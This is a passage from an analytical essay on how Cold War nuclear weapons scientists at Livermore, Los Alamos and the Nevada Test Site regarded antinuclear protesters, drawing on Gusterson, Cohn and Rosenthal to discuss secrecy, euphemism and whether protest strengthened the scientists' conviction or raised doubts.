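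The 1996 notice also reminded employees that the First Amendment protected the protests. Merlino likewise described the people he arrested as "expressing themselves". None of the people quoted here argued that the demonstrators owed their freedom to protest to the weapons they were protesting against, though that would have been a natural argument for a believer in deterrence. Nor does any of them describe a protester calling him a murderer.

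Symens-Bucher comes closest to describing such an accusation. She said that test site workers would surely have preferred her group's friendly signs to people yelling at them and calling them Nazis, but she did not say when or where anyone had done so. She also doubted that friendliness had helped much. Her group had tried to show the workers that it loved them and disliked only what they did, but she came to believe that most of them could not make that distinction. If she was right, scientists could have felt accused even by protesters who were trying not to accuse them.

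The churches may have hurt the scientists more than the demonstrators did. MIT News reports that some weapons scientists suffered greatly over their work, especially Christians who saw local churches attack the laboratory. Yet Yee writes that churches in the town of Livermore took a very different position from their national organisations. Both accounts could be true if the criticism came from churches elsewhere in the region, or from the denominations' leaders. A Catholic designer could dismiss a demonstrator more easily than his own bishops, who had accepted deterrence only temporarily.

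### What the protesters said about the scientists

The title of Aron's article, the harshest in this literature, compares the laboratory's celebration of the environment to celebrating Brotherhood Week at Auschwitz. Brotherhood Week was an American campaign for tolerance between religious groups. The comparison is mainly a charge of hypocrisy, but it also likens the laboratory to a place of mass murder. A weapons designer would have replied that no Livermore warhead had killed anyone in war, while Auschwitz existed to kill people.

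Aron accuses the scientists of denial, which in psychology means keeping painful thoughts out of consciousness. Her article mentions Auschwitz only in its title and does not call the scientists killers, and she describes the chemist as a "gentle, intelligent woman". She compares the laboratory's public displays to a medieval morality play in which characters such as Good Works and Fate distract the audience from the villain, Radiation. Good Works, which stood for biomedical and environmental research, got about 5 per cent of a $368 million budget but appeared in every show. Fate appeared when the chemist said that she worried less about radiation than about the heart disease in her family. When Aron asked the manager of the plutonium facility about employees' high rate of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, he suggested that fluorescent lighting might be responsible.

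Aron described how the laboratory presented itself to visitors, and she spoke to few of its scientists. The chemist was staffing an exhibition, and nothing in the article shows that she worked on weapons. Aron also admitted that everybody needs some denial to live with nuclear weapons. Her article is therefore better evidence of how an activist understood the laboratory than of how its weapons designers thought.

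Other critics thought the scientists were indifferent. Donald King, an administrator who left the laboratory and joined the antinuclear movement, said most employees had taken their jobs because they needed work and the pay was good, and had never thought much about whether the work was moral. Gusterson quotes him in *Nuclear Rites*, in a passage that the Los Alamos Study Group has posted. King included himself among those who had come for the pay, which makes his criticism easier to believe and less insulting than Aron's title.

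### The high school debate

Gusterson, too, had little idea of the scientists as people. He had devoted himself to undoing their work without having met them, and he told Dreifus that until his high school debate with Tom Ramos, "people on the other side of the debate were very abstract to me". MIT News dates the softening of Gusterson's views to that debate, but he told Dreifus that he began to wonder what kind of people the designers were, not that Ramos had persuaded him about the arms race.

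In a debate, each person has to answer the other's reasons in front of an audience, and nobody gets arrested. A blockade can stop a laboratory for a morning, which a debate can't, but it gives neither side a chance to explain itself. We can't conclude much from this one debate, though. Other activists presumably debated Livermore scientists without wanting to live among them, and nobody interviewed those activists about it. Dreifus and MIT News give only Gusterson's side, so we don't know from them whether the debate changed Ramos's view of protesters.

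### Whether the two sides were alike

After two years among the scientists, Gusterson concluded that they and the protesters resembled each other in surprising ways. According to the publisher's summary of *Nuclear Rites*, he linked the rise of the antinuclear movement to changing gender roles and an economy moving away from manufacturing. He thought both groups expressed the hopes and anxieties of a middle class that felt increasingly threatened.

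There is good evidence that the scientists and the demonstrators had similar backgrounds. Gusterson found liberal politics and churchgoing among the weapons scientists, and he said in his public talk that they also supported women's rights. The blockaders interviewed by The Christian Science Monitor in 1982 would have fitted in at many of the same churches and dinner parties. Barbara Levy, one of the informal leaders, was a San Francisco bookstore owner who said that even her stockbroker expected to join her one day. The movement also included clergy and lawyers.

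Symens-Bucher's father's cousin designed weapons at Livermore for his whole career. Soon after she served her jail sentence, they met at a family picnic, and everyone was nervous. On a walk together, she learned that he believed God had called him to design weapons, just as she believed God had called her to oppose them. Her husband had been a captain in the Marines before he became a Franciscan friar and went to jail for protesting at Livermore. She had once thought that nobody from the military belonged in the order, but she came to believe that the same wish to serve and protect had led him to both the Marines and the order.

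These similarities mean the conflict can't be explained simply as conservatives building the bomb and liberals opposing it. Two people with the same politics and the same faith could take opposite sides because they disagreed about deterrence, or because one of them had needed a job in physics. But similar backgrounds do not show that middle-class anxiety produced both the weapons work and the protests. Millions of middle-class Americans lived through the same economic changes and neither designed warheads nor blocked roads. To support the claim, one would have to show that the scientists and protesters were more anxious than those people, or anxious about different things.

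The scientists and demonstrators also differed in gender. Leonard Post, a lawyer who advised the blockaders, said that women led the new movement more often than not, while Gusterson found vastly more men than women among the weapons scientists. Changing gender roles might help explain why such a movement appeared at the laboratory, but they would be a reason for the two groups to differ.

The essay on the Los Alamos hearings reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that neither the technicians nor their opponents could understand the other side, and describes each as the other's "shadow", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for what a person does not acknowledge in himself. The technicians compared radiation doses, while their opponents objected to the purpose that produced the waste and so did not see a death from radon at home and a death from a weapons plant as the same kind of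 thing. This account fits the argument about waste better than the blockades, because Kahn and the people in the road were at least arguing about the same question, whether these weapons made war less likely. The essay also calls its descriptions of the two groups caricatures.

Yee's review does not report what the people who commented at the end of the book thought of the comparison, so it is unclear whether the scientists recognised themselves in it. Gusterson thought the designer who came to his talk in a loincloth was making fun of an anthropologist who treated physicists as a primitive tribe. If so, the designer was objecting to being studied, and a protester could have made the same objection.

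### Los Alamos

Los Alamos staff could meet their opponents at public hearings, such as those of 1990, or on the anniversaries of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings. On the sixty-seventh anniversary, the town's police chief shook hands with a protester, and police arrested six people for blocking traffic. Gordon and Kendall, in *Mutual Respect Framed LANL Protest*, described mutual respect between police and protesters. Three years later, The New York Times' *Peace Activists Descend on Los Alamos, but Residents Remain Indifferent* (2015) reported that residents seemed to understand and tolerate the protest, but none joined it. Margie Lane, 89, sat near the protesters. She remembered feeling that the world was no longer safe when she heard about the bombings. She also thought well of the laboratory, where her late husband had built equipment for the scientists. At another anniversary march,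 which had 85 people, some drivers shouted insults and others honked in support, as DeRoma reported in *Peace activists descend on Los Alamos*.

These accounts date from well after the Cold War and describe police and residents more than weapons designers, but they suggest that the protesters' main difficulty at Los Alamos was getting people to pay attention. According to Masco's *The Billboard Campaign* (2005), the Los Alamos Study Group put up billboards to make residents and visitors notice a weapons complex they could not otherwise see. New Mexico contained two of the three national weapons laboratories, and activists there faced what *The Billboard Campaign* calls "structures of silencing and patronage". So many livelihoods in the state depended on the laboratories that people had good reason not to discuss them. Some people did oppose the protesters openly, and the chapter on Santa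 Fe activism in Masco's *The Nuclear Borderlands* has a section on "anti-antinuclear activists".

### The Nevada Test Site

Relations were friendliest at the Nevada Test Site. In 1982 Symens-Bucher joined a Franciscan vigil there during Lent, and in 1984 she helped found the Nevada Desert Experience, which continued the vigils. Its founders disliked the mass blockades at places like Livermore and wanted to talk to the people they opposed. During the first vigil, the workers' cars had to slow down as they approached the gate. Somebody dropped off coffee and doughnuts one morning, and somebody else threw out rocks with notes attached. She remembered the notes as supportive. The activists also took coffee and doughnuts to places in Las Vegas where workers boarded their buses, but only once or twice.

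When the demonstrators invited General Mahlon Gates to their office for cookies and lemonade, he gave Symens-Bucher an explanation of their disagreement that had little to do with nuclear strategy. As she understood him, the Second World War had taught him to trust the government, while Vietnam and Watergate had taught her not to. This explains less about the Livermore scientists, some of whom had marched against the Vietnam War before going to work for the same government.

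Merlino became the activists' closest friend on the other side. He greeted many of them by first name. When they asked whether he was going to arrest them again, he said he would if they crossed the line. He hugged Sister Rosemary Lynch, one of the organisers, although he didn't approve of what she was doing. Father Louis Vitale, another organiser, exasperated him by crossing again fifteen minutes after each release, until about midnight. When Symens-Bucher married a man she had got to know at the vigils, Merlino sent a gift.

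Merlino could also feel hurt by the protesters. After officials took five activists on a tour of the site, the activists were so shaken by the craters that they turned around and crossed the line. Merlino asked how they could do that to people who had just shown them hospitality. Symens-Bucher said it was one of the hardest times she ever crossed, and that it made her question how sure she was of being right.

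Merlino found it easier to like the protesters than a weapons designer would have, because he was a police officer and they were not asking him to give up his life's work. He also spent whole days beside them, while the workers drove past. Prosecutors soon stopped taking most of the cases to court, so an arrest usually led only to a ticket and a long ride home, whereas a blockader at Livermore might spend days in jail. The group was small enough to consider four or five hundred people a big demonstration, and other peace activists complained that it had gone soft.

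The workers said little. Merlino guessed that many of them disapproved because an end to testing would eliminate perhaps five thousand jobs, but he added that nobody had ever told him so. Supporters and opponents of testing once stood with placards on opposite sides of the highway, twenty feet apart, and he did not need to intervene. A few workers and demonstrators became friends. In the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Peter Ediger*, another activist describes a continuing relationship with people who worked at the site, especially Robert Nelson, whom Symens-Bucher credited with changing how she thought about the two sides.

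Her longest conversation with a weapons scientist began at a conference around 2005, when a man of nearly eighty, whom she calls Paul, saw that she had been active at the test site. He told her he was the man who had made the hydrogen bomb, although no one person made it. When she asked how he felt about that, he said he had no regrets. She invited him to lunch, and over the next four days he talked to her about his work. He said he had told her more than he had ever told his wife. She doubted that he would have approached her twenty years earlier, when she was surer that she was right.

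## How moral questions stayed private inside the laboratories

Paul, the elderly scientist who talked to an activist for four days about his weapons work, had never told his wife as much. Many weapons scientists kept their thoughts about the work to themselves, which helps explain how they could take the protesters' criticism seriously and still carry on.

Absorbing criticism means taking it in, and even feeling it, without changing the work. People who ignore criticism are never troubled by it. At the New Mexico laboratories, according to Kirkus Reviews, people spoke of peace activists as "drag-tailed people who come up here in vans". People who deny criticism reject it as false or refuse to think about it. Those who find it persuasive act on it, for instance by asking for different work or resigning.

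A Los Alamos engineer worried that she was working on something that could kill people. She settled on reasoning that she told Debra Rosenthal was probably a cop-out, and went on with the job. In an extract from Rosenthal's book posted by the Los Alamos Study Group, the engineer says she sees no conflict between her work and her Christian principles, but adds that this may be because she does not think about them very deeply.

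A weapons scientist who hears criticism and keeps working isn't always at fault. If deterrence prevents war, a conscientious designer ought to take his critics seriously and design the warhead anyway. To an outsider, he would look much like a colleague who had merely got used to a bad conscience.

### Private ethics

In every life history he recorded, Gusterson asked whether the scientist had thought about the ethics of the work before taking the job. He said in his public talk that people repeatedly told him he was lucky to be talking to them, because they thought about ethics and their colleagues did not. He concluded that many of them thought about ethics, but that the laboratory gave them no place to do so together.

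At least some of the scientists must have been wrong about their colleagues. Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately think something and each believes that the others do not. Suppose, for illustration, that thirty of the forty physicists in a division had doubts, and each thought only two or three others shared them. Nobody would speak up in a meeting because nobody would expect support, and each would take the silence as proof that the rest were untroubled. A blockade could then disturb all thirty without any of them learning that the others were disturbed too.

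Donald King, the former Livermore administrator, may have made the same mistake when he said that most employees had hardly thought about the morality of their work, since he was judging people who did not talk about it. The passage of *Nuclear Rites* that quotes King, posted by the Los Alamos Study Group, also quotes Rosenthal's finding that scientists at Los Alamos and at Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, never discussed the ethics of their own work. Rosenthal and Gusterson studied different laboratories and had different opinions of the scientists, so their agreement about this silence is good evidence of it.

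It is less certain how much the scientists thought about ethics without discussing it. A physicist is unlikely to tell an anthropologist who asks about ethics that he has never considered it, and most people think they are more scrupulous than their neighbours. Some of Gusterson's subjects had probably thought about it less than they told him.

The silence also had limits. Scientists at all the laboratories gave the argument from deterrence in nearly the same words, which would hardly have happened if they had never discussed why the work was right. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which opposes nuclear weapons, summarises a study of Livermore as finding that the laboratory gradually turned its researchers into consequentialists (people who judge an act by its results) who had great confidence in deterrence. The foundation also says that the laboratory left them to weigh the morality of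 their work alone. These claims can both be true if people at Livermore repeated the justification to one another and kept their doubts to themselves.

Because nobody settled these questions together, people could even disagree about whether they worked on weapons. Rosenthal asked three members of a small group at Sandia, which fired an eighty-foot gun to study shock waves, how much of their work was weapons work. The technician said three-quarters and a newly hired physicist said about 5 per cent. An older colleague objected to the question. A Los Alamos scientist called Elton, whose research all had weapons applications but no weapons funding, settled on half. Publishers Weekly's review of Rosenthal's *At the Heart of the Bomb* says that many of the technicians saw themselves as working on a small, interesting part of a larger project rather than on bombs.

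The weapons designers could not avoid the question this way. They told Rosenthal that they spent 95 to 100 per cent of their time on weapons. A designer who heard demonstrators condemn the bomb knew they meant his work.

### Secrecy

Within six months of being hired, new staff at Los Alamos and Sandia usually received a "Q clearance", which allowed them to see secret weapons data. Rosenthal, in extracts posted by the Los Alamos Study Group, describes the habits they then had to learn. Leaving a safe's dial on the last number of the combination was an infraction, and so was keeping a radio with a tape recorder in the office. Sandia employees lost their jobs after three infractions. One man there complained that he had to carry highly classified papers to the bathroom under his arm when he was working on them.

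According to Yee, *Nuclear Rites* treats the security clearance as a rite of passage. In the book, Gusterson calls secrecy the "anvil" on which the laboratory forged a new scientist's identity. Secrecy set the scientists apart as a privileged and rather isolated elite and taught them loyalty to the group. It also made them feel that somebody might be watching them, and some began to monitor their own behavior.

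Much of the burden fell on the scientists' families. Gusterson said in the Caldicott interview that wives told him they were "science widows" because their husbands were away for long periods before a test and could not say what was on their minds when they came home. MIT News reports that a scientist could not complain in detail about a bad day at the office.

But no security rule stopped a scientist from telling his wife that he wondered whether it was right to build hydrogen bombs. Gusterson also found that the laboratory applied its rules unevenly and that scientists disagreed widely about what they meant. I suspect that secrecy kept moral questions private mostly through habit. People who had avoided talking about their work at home for years would find it hard to start with the most painful part.

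Secrecy also gave the scientists a reason to discount critics, because an outsider might always be missing some classified fact. The best evidence that people used technical knowledge this way concerns nuclear strategists, whom the feminist scholar Carol Cohn studied for a year from the summer of 1984. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn 1987) describes how the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded when she spoke plain English, however well informed her questions were. When she switched to phrases such as "escalation dominance", they talked to her at length, but she found she could no longer say what worried her in a vocabulary that had no place even for the word "peace".

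Critics sometimes lacked relevant facts. For instance, whether the United States could detect secret Soviet tests was partly a technical question. But nobody can tell from a warhead's yield whether it is wrong to threaten a city with it, and a bishop or a bookseller knew as much about that moral question as a weapons designer did.

Secrecy also kept the scientists from getting useful criticism. A young Los Alamos designer told Rosenthal that his group's work had no peer review, so people could do very bad technical work without anyone knowing. He thought some colleagues mistook 1955 physics for the latest research.

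### Devices, babies and bodies

Gusterson told Caldicott that the designers always called what they lowered down the hole in Nevada a "device", never a bomb. They described people in a nuclear explosion as "carbonised" rather than burned to death, and the dead as "collateral damage". These last two terms are harder to excuse than "device", which had an innocent reason, since an experimental assembly in a shaft was often not yet a weapon that anybody could drop.

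Birth metaphors were common, too. The wartime scientists called the first bomb "Oppenheimer's baby", and when Edward Teller's hydrogen bomb worked in 1952, he sent Los Alamos a telegram, quoted by Cohn, that read "It's a boy." Missiles had "umbilical cords". Caldicott recalled Gusterson describing a scientist who spoke of needing to push, and of postnatal depression after the test.

Brian Easlea, an academic influenced by psychoanalysis, thought such language revealed men's envy of women's power to give birth. When Gusterson asked the scientists about it, they said everybody uses birth metaphors for creative work. The metaphor is surely common, and "daughter product", one of Gusterson's examples, is the ordinary physics term for what a radioactive atom decays into. Gusterson wondered whether the scientists were also trying to say that they were on the side of life. Cohn's approach is more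 useful because it does not require guessing at motives. She argued that the imagery came from the wider culture and so could not show what a particular speaker wanted. She asked instead how it affected the people who used it.

Cohn noticed the effect on herself. The more she spoke this language, the less she feared nuclear war. Learning the acronyms was absorbing and even fun, and it kept her mind on vocabulary instead of explosions. Fluency also gave her a sense of control over the subject. The language described nuclear war from the position of someone using the weapons. To show the difference, she set a novelist's description of burned, faceless people screaming in the dust beside a general's remarks on keeping communications working in a "nuclear environment". The general's vocabulary had no words for what the novelist described. Larkin (2025) argues in *The Rational World of Defense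 Intellectuals—Revisited* that Cohn's criticisms are still relevant to nuclear strategy.

Cohn's subjects were strategists, not warhead designers, but Gusterson found something similar at Livermore. According to MIT Technology Review, most of the scientists he spoke to mentioned what their bombs could do to people only in passing. He thought they had come to see human bodies as components that interact mechanically with blast waves and flying glass. Years of calculating these effects could plausibly lead to that view, though a doctor who studies car crashes may talk the same way and still care about the passengers.

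Three scientists who had watched explosions above ground reacted differently. One described the result as interesting and spectacular. Another called it stunning but admitted to a "very heavy feeling" that left him with lasting misgivings, and his is the clearest case of absorption among the three. The third was the man whose terror eventually led him to leave weapons work. He could talk as technically as any of his colleagues, but technical language had not protected him from that terror. Once testing moved underground, designers no longer felt the heat and the shock wave, and Gusterson thought this made it easier to forget what the weapons could do.

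Unlike the laboratories, doctors in the peace movement described in detail what a bomb would do to a body. Gusterson thought activists embraced the feeling of vulnerability that weapons scientists had to suppress. The reviewer in MIT Technology Review, who had interviewed many activists for his own book, objected that they were not driven by fear for themselves. They told him they felt responsible for the world they would leave behind. If he is right, a scientist who overcame all fear of the bomb would still not have addressed the activists' concern.

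### What a nuclear test seemed to prove

A leading designer spent about eighteen months preparing for a test, and as it approached had little time or energy for anything else, including the protesters at the gates. The laboratory trained designers as apprentices until they got a test of their own, which is partly why Gusterson saw tests as rites of initiation. After a test, designers often felt let down, and some went back to look at the craters their tests had made. MIT Technology Review reports that Gusterson called the scientists' passion for invention "a source of binding energy" that held them together when outsiders questioned their mission.

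Gusterson thought tests also reassured the scientists, because designers saw their predictions of how a device would behave come true. He told Dreifus that this was how, at a deep unconscious level, the scientists convinced themselves that they controlled the weapons and not the other way around. According to MIT Technology Review, his book went further, describing the tests as a "symbolic simulation" of deterrence itself. If skilled people could make such a violent explosion behave as they expected, they could presumably also manage the threat of nuclear war.

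The conclusion doesn't follow, because a successful test showed that the designers understood how their device would behave, but not how a frightened government would behave in a crisis. The designers could probably see this, which is why Gusterson put the belief in their unconscious. That makes his claim hard to check, since a designer who disagreed could be unaware of his own reasons. Gusterson also said that scientists just like to do experiments.

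Comparing people who had conducted tests with people who had not would help show whether testing gave designers their confidence in deterrence. Sarah Scoles heard the same faith in deterrence at all the weapons laboratories decades after testing ended, when many employees were too young to have taken part in a test. The strategists Cohn studied had never conducted tests either, and they seemed to get their feeling of control from words. Tests may have strengthened the designers' confidence, but scientists could evidently become confident without them. It would also help to know whether designers whose tests failed became less sure of deterrence.

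### Why Gusterson stopped having nightmares

Gusterson stopped having nightmares about nuclear war, and he compared the change to that of a monogamous anthropologist who lives for years with a polygamous people and comes to find it natural for a man to have four wives. Gusterson had no clearance and designed no weapons, so neither secrecy nor the experience of a test can explain why the nightmares stopped. But he did spend time with the scientists and share their way of talking.

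There are other possible explanations. The Cold War ended soon after his main period of fieldwork, and by 2002, when he described the change to Dreifus, many people had presumably stopped dreaming about a Soviet attack. His views may also have begun to soften earlier, at the high school debate. Cohn's experience is better evidence because she lost some of her fear within about a year, in the mid-1980s. Neither of them came to share their subjects' opinions, and Cohn still thought the strategists' work was fundamentally destructive. So a person can become comfortable around the bomb without deciding that it is right, and a scientist's calm is weak evidence of how good his reasons were.

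Gusterson attributed the scientists' calm to socialisation, the process by which a community teaches new members how to think and feel. In a passage of *Nuclear Rites* quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, he wrote that the laboratory shaped its employees' fears and joys as well as their beliefs. Lifton, the psychiatrist who spoke of denial, thought the fear was still there and that people had shut it out. A catalogue abstract of *The genocidal mentality*, a book he co-wrote, defines "nuclear numbing" as psychological conditioning that makes the possibility of nuclear war seem natural. The two accounts differ over whether a calm scientist is hiding fear from himself, but they overlap, since a community can also condition its members, and Gusterson allowed that the birth metaphors could be a form of denial.

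When Gusterson asked weapons scientists whether they had nightmares about nuclear war, they said, "No, of course not." A person without fear and a person in denial would both say this, so asking scientists won't settle which they are.

If Lifton is right, the fear should show up elsewhere, perhaps in drinking, illness or excessive justification. In Los Alamos Study Group's *Moral Inversion*, an extract from *Hiroshima in America* (1995), Lifton and Greg Mitchell argue that Americans' estimates of the lives saved by the bombing of Japan rose over the years because people felt uneasy about the bombing. One could check whether designers' claims for deterrence rose in a similar way. Gusterson often found emotional distance in the scientists' marriages, but this may not support Lifton, because secrecy and long absences would be enough to cause it, as would temperament. In Los Alamos Study Group's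 *Community Life*, another extract from Rosenthal, a Unitarian minister named Arnink says that he had to explain empathy to the scientists who came to him for marriage counselling. He thought most people in the town believed that every problem had a technological fix, and that they might have been born that way, or learned it as children or in their training.

The laboratories may have attracted people who were never much afraid, a possibility that Arnink's uncertainty raises and that neither Gusterson's explanation nor Lifton's covers. To find out, a researcher would have to interview physicists before they accepted a job, again after several years and again after they left, and compare them with physicists who had turned the same job down. If the recruits were calm from the start, that would suggest the laboratories had hired people who were already calm. If they became calmer year by year,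 at home as well as at work, Gusterson's explanation, socialisation, would be the better one. If signs of distress persisted under the calm, and fear came back suddenly when something reminded them of what a bomb does, that would support Lifton's.

Gusterson met his subjects after they had joined, so he could not make these comparisons. For now, socialisation seems to me the better explanation, mainly because he and Cohn lost their fear without having built anything they needed to excuse. It did not work on everybody, since the man who was terrified by the explosion had learned to talk like his colleagues but still gave up weapons work.

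## Whether protest strengthened the scientists' conviction or raised doubts

The scientist who gave up weapons work did so because an explosion terrified him, not because of protesters. Protest could also have raised doubts among his colleagues, or it could have reinforced their commitment. Reinforcement here means that criticism makes a person more committed to the work, and doubt means that he becomes less sure the work is right, whether or not he acts on it.

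We can tell whether protest strengthened a scientist's conviction or raised doubts only if we know what the scientist thought beforehand. A designer who firmly defended deterrence in 1988 may have defended it just as firmly in 1980. If the blockades strengthened his conviction, he might have turned down other work, begun to argue for deterrence in public, or named the protesters as a reason for staying. If they raised doubts, he might have requested a transfer, asked his colleagues awkward questions, or confided in his wife or his minister.

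Doubt is harder to find than conviction, because people at the laboratories kept moral questions to themselves and officials discouraged open disagreement. The University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the Special Committee of the Academic Senate* (1989) quotes a 1988 speech at Livermore in which Energy Secretary Herrington said he favoured freedom of expression inside the laboratory, but not scientists taking opposite sides in public if that would damage the laboratory. Scientists in the audience who had doubts would probably have kept quiet about them.

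### The argument that protest backfires

The usual argument for reinforcement runs as follows:

1. Weapons scientists had given years to their work, and protesters told them it was immoral.
2. People who have invested heavily in something find it painful to think that it is wrong, and they ease the pain by finding more reasons to think it right.
3. People whom outsiders attack also draw closer together and supply one another with such reasons.
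4. The protests therefore left the scientists more convinced than before.

The second premise comes from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger set out in 1957. Dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they have done. The theory's best-known case study is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), which Festinger wrote with Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe. According to the book, when neither the saucers nor the flood arrived, the group decided that its own goodness had saved the world and began to seek the publicity it had avoided.

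*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) draws on newly unsealed archives to argue that this account is false and that its authors knew it. Martin's followers had been trying to win converts well before the date of the flood. Afterwards Martin recanted, and the group soon broke up. Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the story. Kelly also reports that later studies of other religious groups, including Jehovah's Witnesses, generally found that a failed prediction weakened conviction or recruitment. He thinks scholars overestimate how often such groups survive, because the ones that collapse are harder to find. Interviews with scientists who stayed at a laboratory similarly miss those who left.

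The scholar Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly's critique of *When Prophecy Fails* overlooked how Martin's belief in UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. He also said the study's flaws weakened the theory less than Kelly supposed. He is probably right about the theory, which also rests on laboratory experiments that didn't involve Martin. But the Martin case was the most famous evidence that a committed group believes more strongly when events contradict it, and we can no longer use it to guess what happened at Livermore.

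Even if the theory is sound, it doesn't follow that protest strengthened the scientists' conviction. People who feel dissonance try to reduce it, but believing more strongly is only one way to do so. A designer could also decide that the protesters knew nothing about nuclear weapons, avoid thinking about them, or change jobs. Changing jobs was hard. Gusterson told MIT News that the scientists had "mortgaged their careers to American national defense", since secrecy might prevent them from showing another employer what they had done. That gave designers a strong motive to keep their opinions, but they could do so without becoming more convinced.

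The blockades also differed from Martin's flood prediction, which her followers could see had failed. A thousand people sitting in the road gave scientists no evidence about whether deterrence worked, so a scientist who simply thought the protesters were mistaken had no conflict to resolve.

The nearest thing to evidence that protest strengthened conviction at Livermore is Gusterson's remark about the "binding energy" of the scientists' passion for invention. The remark implies that the scientists were already close and that criticism failed to separate them. The reviews of *Nuclear Rites* by Yee and in MIT Technology Review don't mention any designer who said the protests had made him surer. Protest may have strengthened some people's conviction, but the claim that it did so at Livermore is an inference from general psychology.

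There is better evidence that the conflict drew the protesters together. Haber (1983), in *Livermore Action Group Adopts New Strategy, Fall 1983*, wrote that the group's "shared physical opposition to the state", along with its attention to people's feelings, had strengthened its members' sense of having something in common. She worried that a group that avoided arguments for the sake of unity could end up "held together by warmth and moral righteousness". Critics said something similar about the laboratories, where people also avoided moral arguments.

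### Crowds, churches, professors and neighbours

The blockades had a small but measurable effect on the laboratory's budget. Stallone estimated that security on the largest day cost roughly what Livermore spent on nuclear weapons development every working day. The blockades' effect on the scientists' opinions is much harder to identify. Yee lists the protests at the gates among the troubles of the laboratory's "crisis years", together with a growing antinuclear movement, problems with the university and concern about the environment. These came within a few years of one another, so even a scientist who remembered becoming uneasy in the 1980s might not have known which one was the cause.

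The churches are the only one of these pressures that anyone has connected with serious distress. MIT News and Yee disagree on whether local churches attacked the laboratory, but both were summarising Gusterson's work, so neither is an independent source. If the attacks came from the national organisations, as Yee's account suggests, they may have been easier to live with, because a scientist could have read that his denomination's leaders condemned the arms race but heard no such criticism from his own minister, whose congregation included many of his colleagues.

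We can't tell from the distress whether the scientists came to doubt their work. A man could suffer because he half suspected that his church was right, or because he loved it but was sure it was wrong. Most of the Christians Gusterson met saw little conflict between their faith and their jobs, so those who suffered were probably a minority. Leroy Matthiesen, a Catholic bishop in Texas, went beyond calling for reflection and urged his parishioners at the Pantex nuclear weapons plant to quit, according to the Catholic magazine America. A historian can count how many people quit after an appeal like that, but a general statement on deterrence doesn't call for any specific action to count.

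Faculty at the University of California began arguing about the laboratories before the blockades. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, a Berkeley professor persuaded the Academic Senate, the faculty's governing body, to review the university's relationship with the laboratories. The following year the faculty voted by 2,278 to 1,712 against ending it. According to the Senate's own history, Governor Jerry Brown and the Labs Conversion Project, the activist group that had handed out leaflets in Livermore's cafeteria, prompted a second review, which reported in 1978. It recommended that the university keep the laboratories but supervise them much more closely. The university dropped the proposed board of overseers after the Department of Energy objected.

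In 1989 six of the eight members of a third committee recommended phasing out the university's responsibility for both laboratories. Only 42 per cent of professors voted on the question the next spring, but 64 per cent of those who did wanted the regents to drop the laboratories. The university's president, David Gardner, still recommended renewing the contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC President Asks Renewal of Pacts for Weapon Labs*. The regents renewed them in November 1992 by 16 votes to 1, according to the newspaper's *UC Renews Pacts With Energy, Weapons Labs*. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* had remarked that the faculty had second thoughts every decade or so and that "it hasn't made much difference".

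Faculty opinion later reversed. When the government opened management of the laboratories to competition, 67 per cent of the 3,271 professors who answered a poll wanted the university to bid and 21 per cent did not, according to the University of California Academic Senate (2004). The questions differed, but wording alone cannot explain so large a change.

Laboratory staff valued the university connection that the professors were voting to end. The 1989 committee interviewed every employee who asked to meet it, and all of them wanted to stay with the university. They said they were "proud" to work for it and praised the "campus-like" atmosphere. People who ask to speak to a committee are likely to be those who care most about the outcome, so the interviews are weak evidence of what other employees thought. They do show why a vote by professors might have hurt more than a protest by strangers.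 The university connection allowed warhead designers to think of themselves as academics.

But the vote did not settle the debate about the bomb. The committee explained why some people thought nuclear weapons prevented war and others thought they made it more likely, then told the faculty to decide for themselves. It objected to secrecy, to the demands on administrators' time, and to what it called the laboratories' "monolithic point of view". A weapons designer could agree with all these objections and conclude only that someone else should manage the laboratory.

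A local campaign came closest to the laboratory's own staff. Marylia Kelley, who had moved to Livermore in 1976 and only slowly realised what the laboratory did, helped to found Tri-Valley CAREs there in 1983. She told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2019) that the founding members included a computer scientist from Sandia and a retired Livermore laboratory employee. *Taking on Goliath* (Pilisuk, 1996), a sympathetic account, describes neighbours meeting in her apartment, canvassing door to door, and learning from people inside the laboratory about breaches of safety rules. They taught themselves environmental law and filled public hearings with witnesses, who spoke for ten minutes each for more than a day. Some were former laboratory employees, and a few still worked there.

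The group's best-known victory was over a waste incinerator at Livermore. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Draft Environmental Impact Statement, Decontamination and Waste Treatment Facility* (1988) described a plan for a new waste plant that included the incinerator, whose chimney would have released small amounts of radioactivity. The laboratory's director, John Nuckolls, eventually proposed to cancel the incinerator and build the rest of the plant, according to The Scientist's *Livermore Decides Not To Blow Its Stack*. This left the laboratory without an approved long-term plan for waste that was both toxic and radioactive.

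Kelley said that laboratory officials credited her group with stopping the incinerator. In *How Not to Construct a Radioactive Waste Incinerator*, Gusterson (2000) also credits the activists, but he adds that they were helped by a temporary alliance with local property developers and by press reports at the time of decades of contamination at nuclear weapons plants. He thought the activists were good at undermining how the government talked about risk, and that people's fears changed as the argument went on. This is evidence against the belief, held by some scientists, that people feared radiation only because they knew too little about it.

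Stopping the incinerator did not require anyone to change their mind about nuclear weapons. A weapons designer who lived downwind might have been glad to see it cancelled. Livermore continued to design warheads. Kelley also told Physics Today about a laboratory employee who brought unclassified pictures of nuclear tests to one of the group's meetings. The employee was not convinced that the world should give up nuclear weapons, but he was "absolutely convinced" that the group did something important by bringing openness to the laboratory. He is one of the few laboratory employees on record as valuing his critics.

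Other employees may have had good reason to keep away. Kelley said that when the laboratory learned that one scientist's wife belonged to the group, his boss took him into the hall and told him he would never advance, and he left. A laboratory spokeswoman said the laboratory knew of no such incident and that employees were free to express their personal views. Kelley's story concerns her own organisation, and Physics Today doesn't name the scientist. If her account is true, a connection to the campaign that listened most carefully to laboratory employees could harm their careers.

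### What the protesters thought they had achieved

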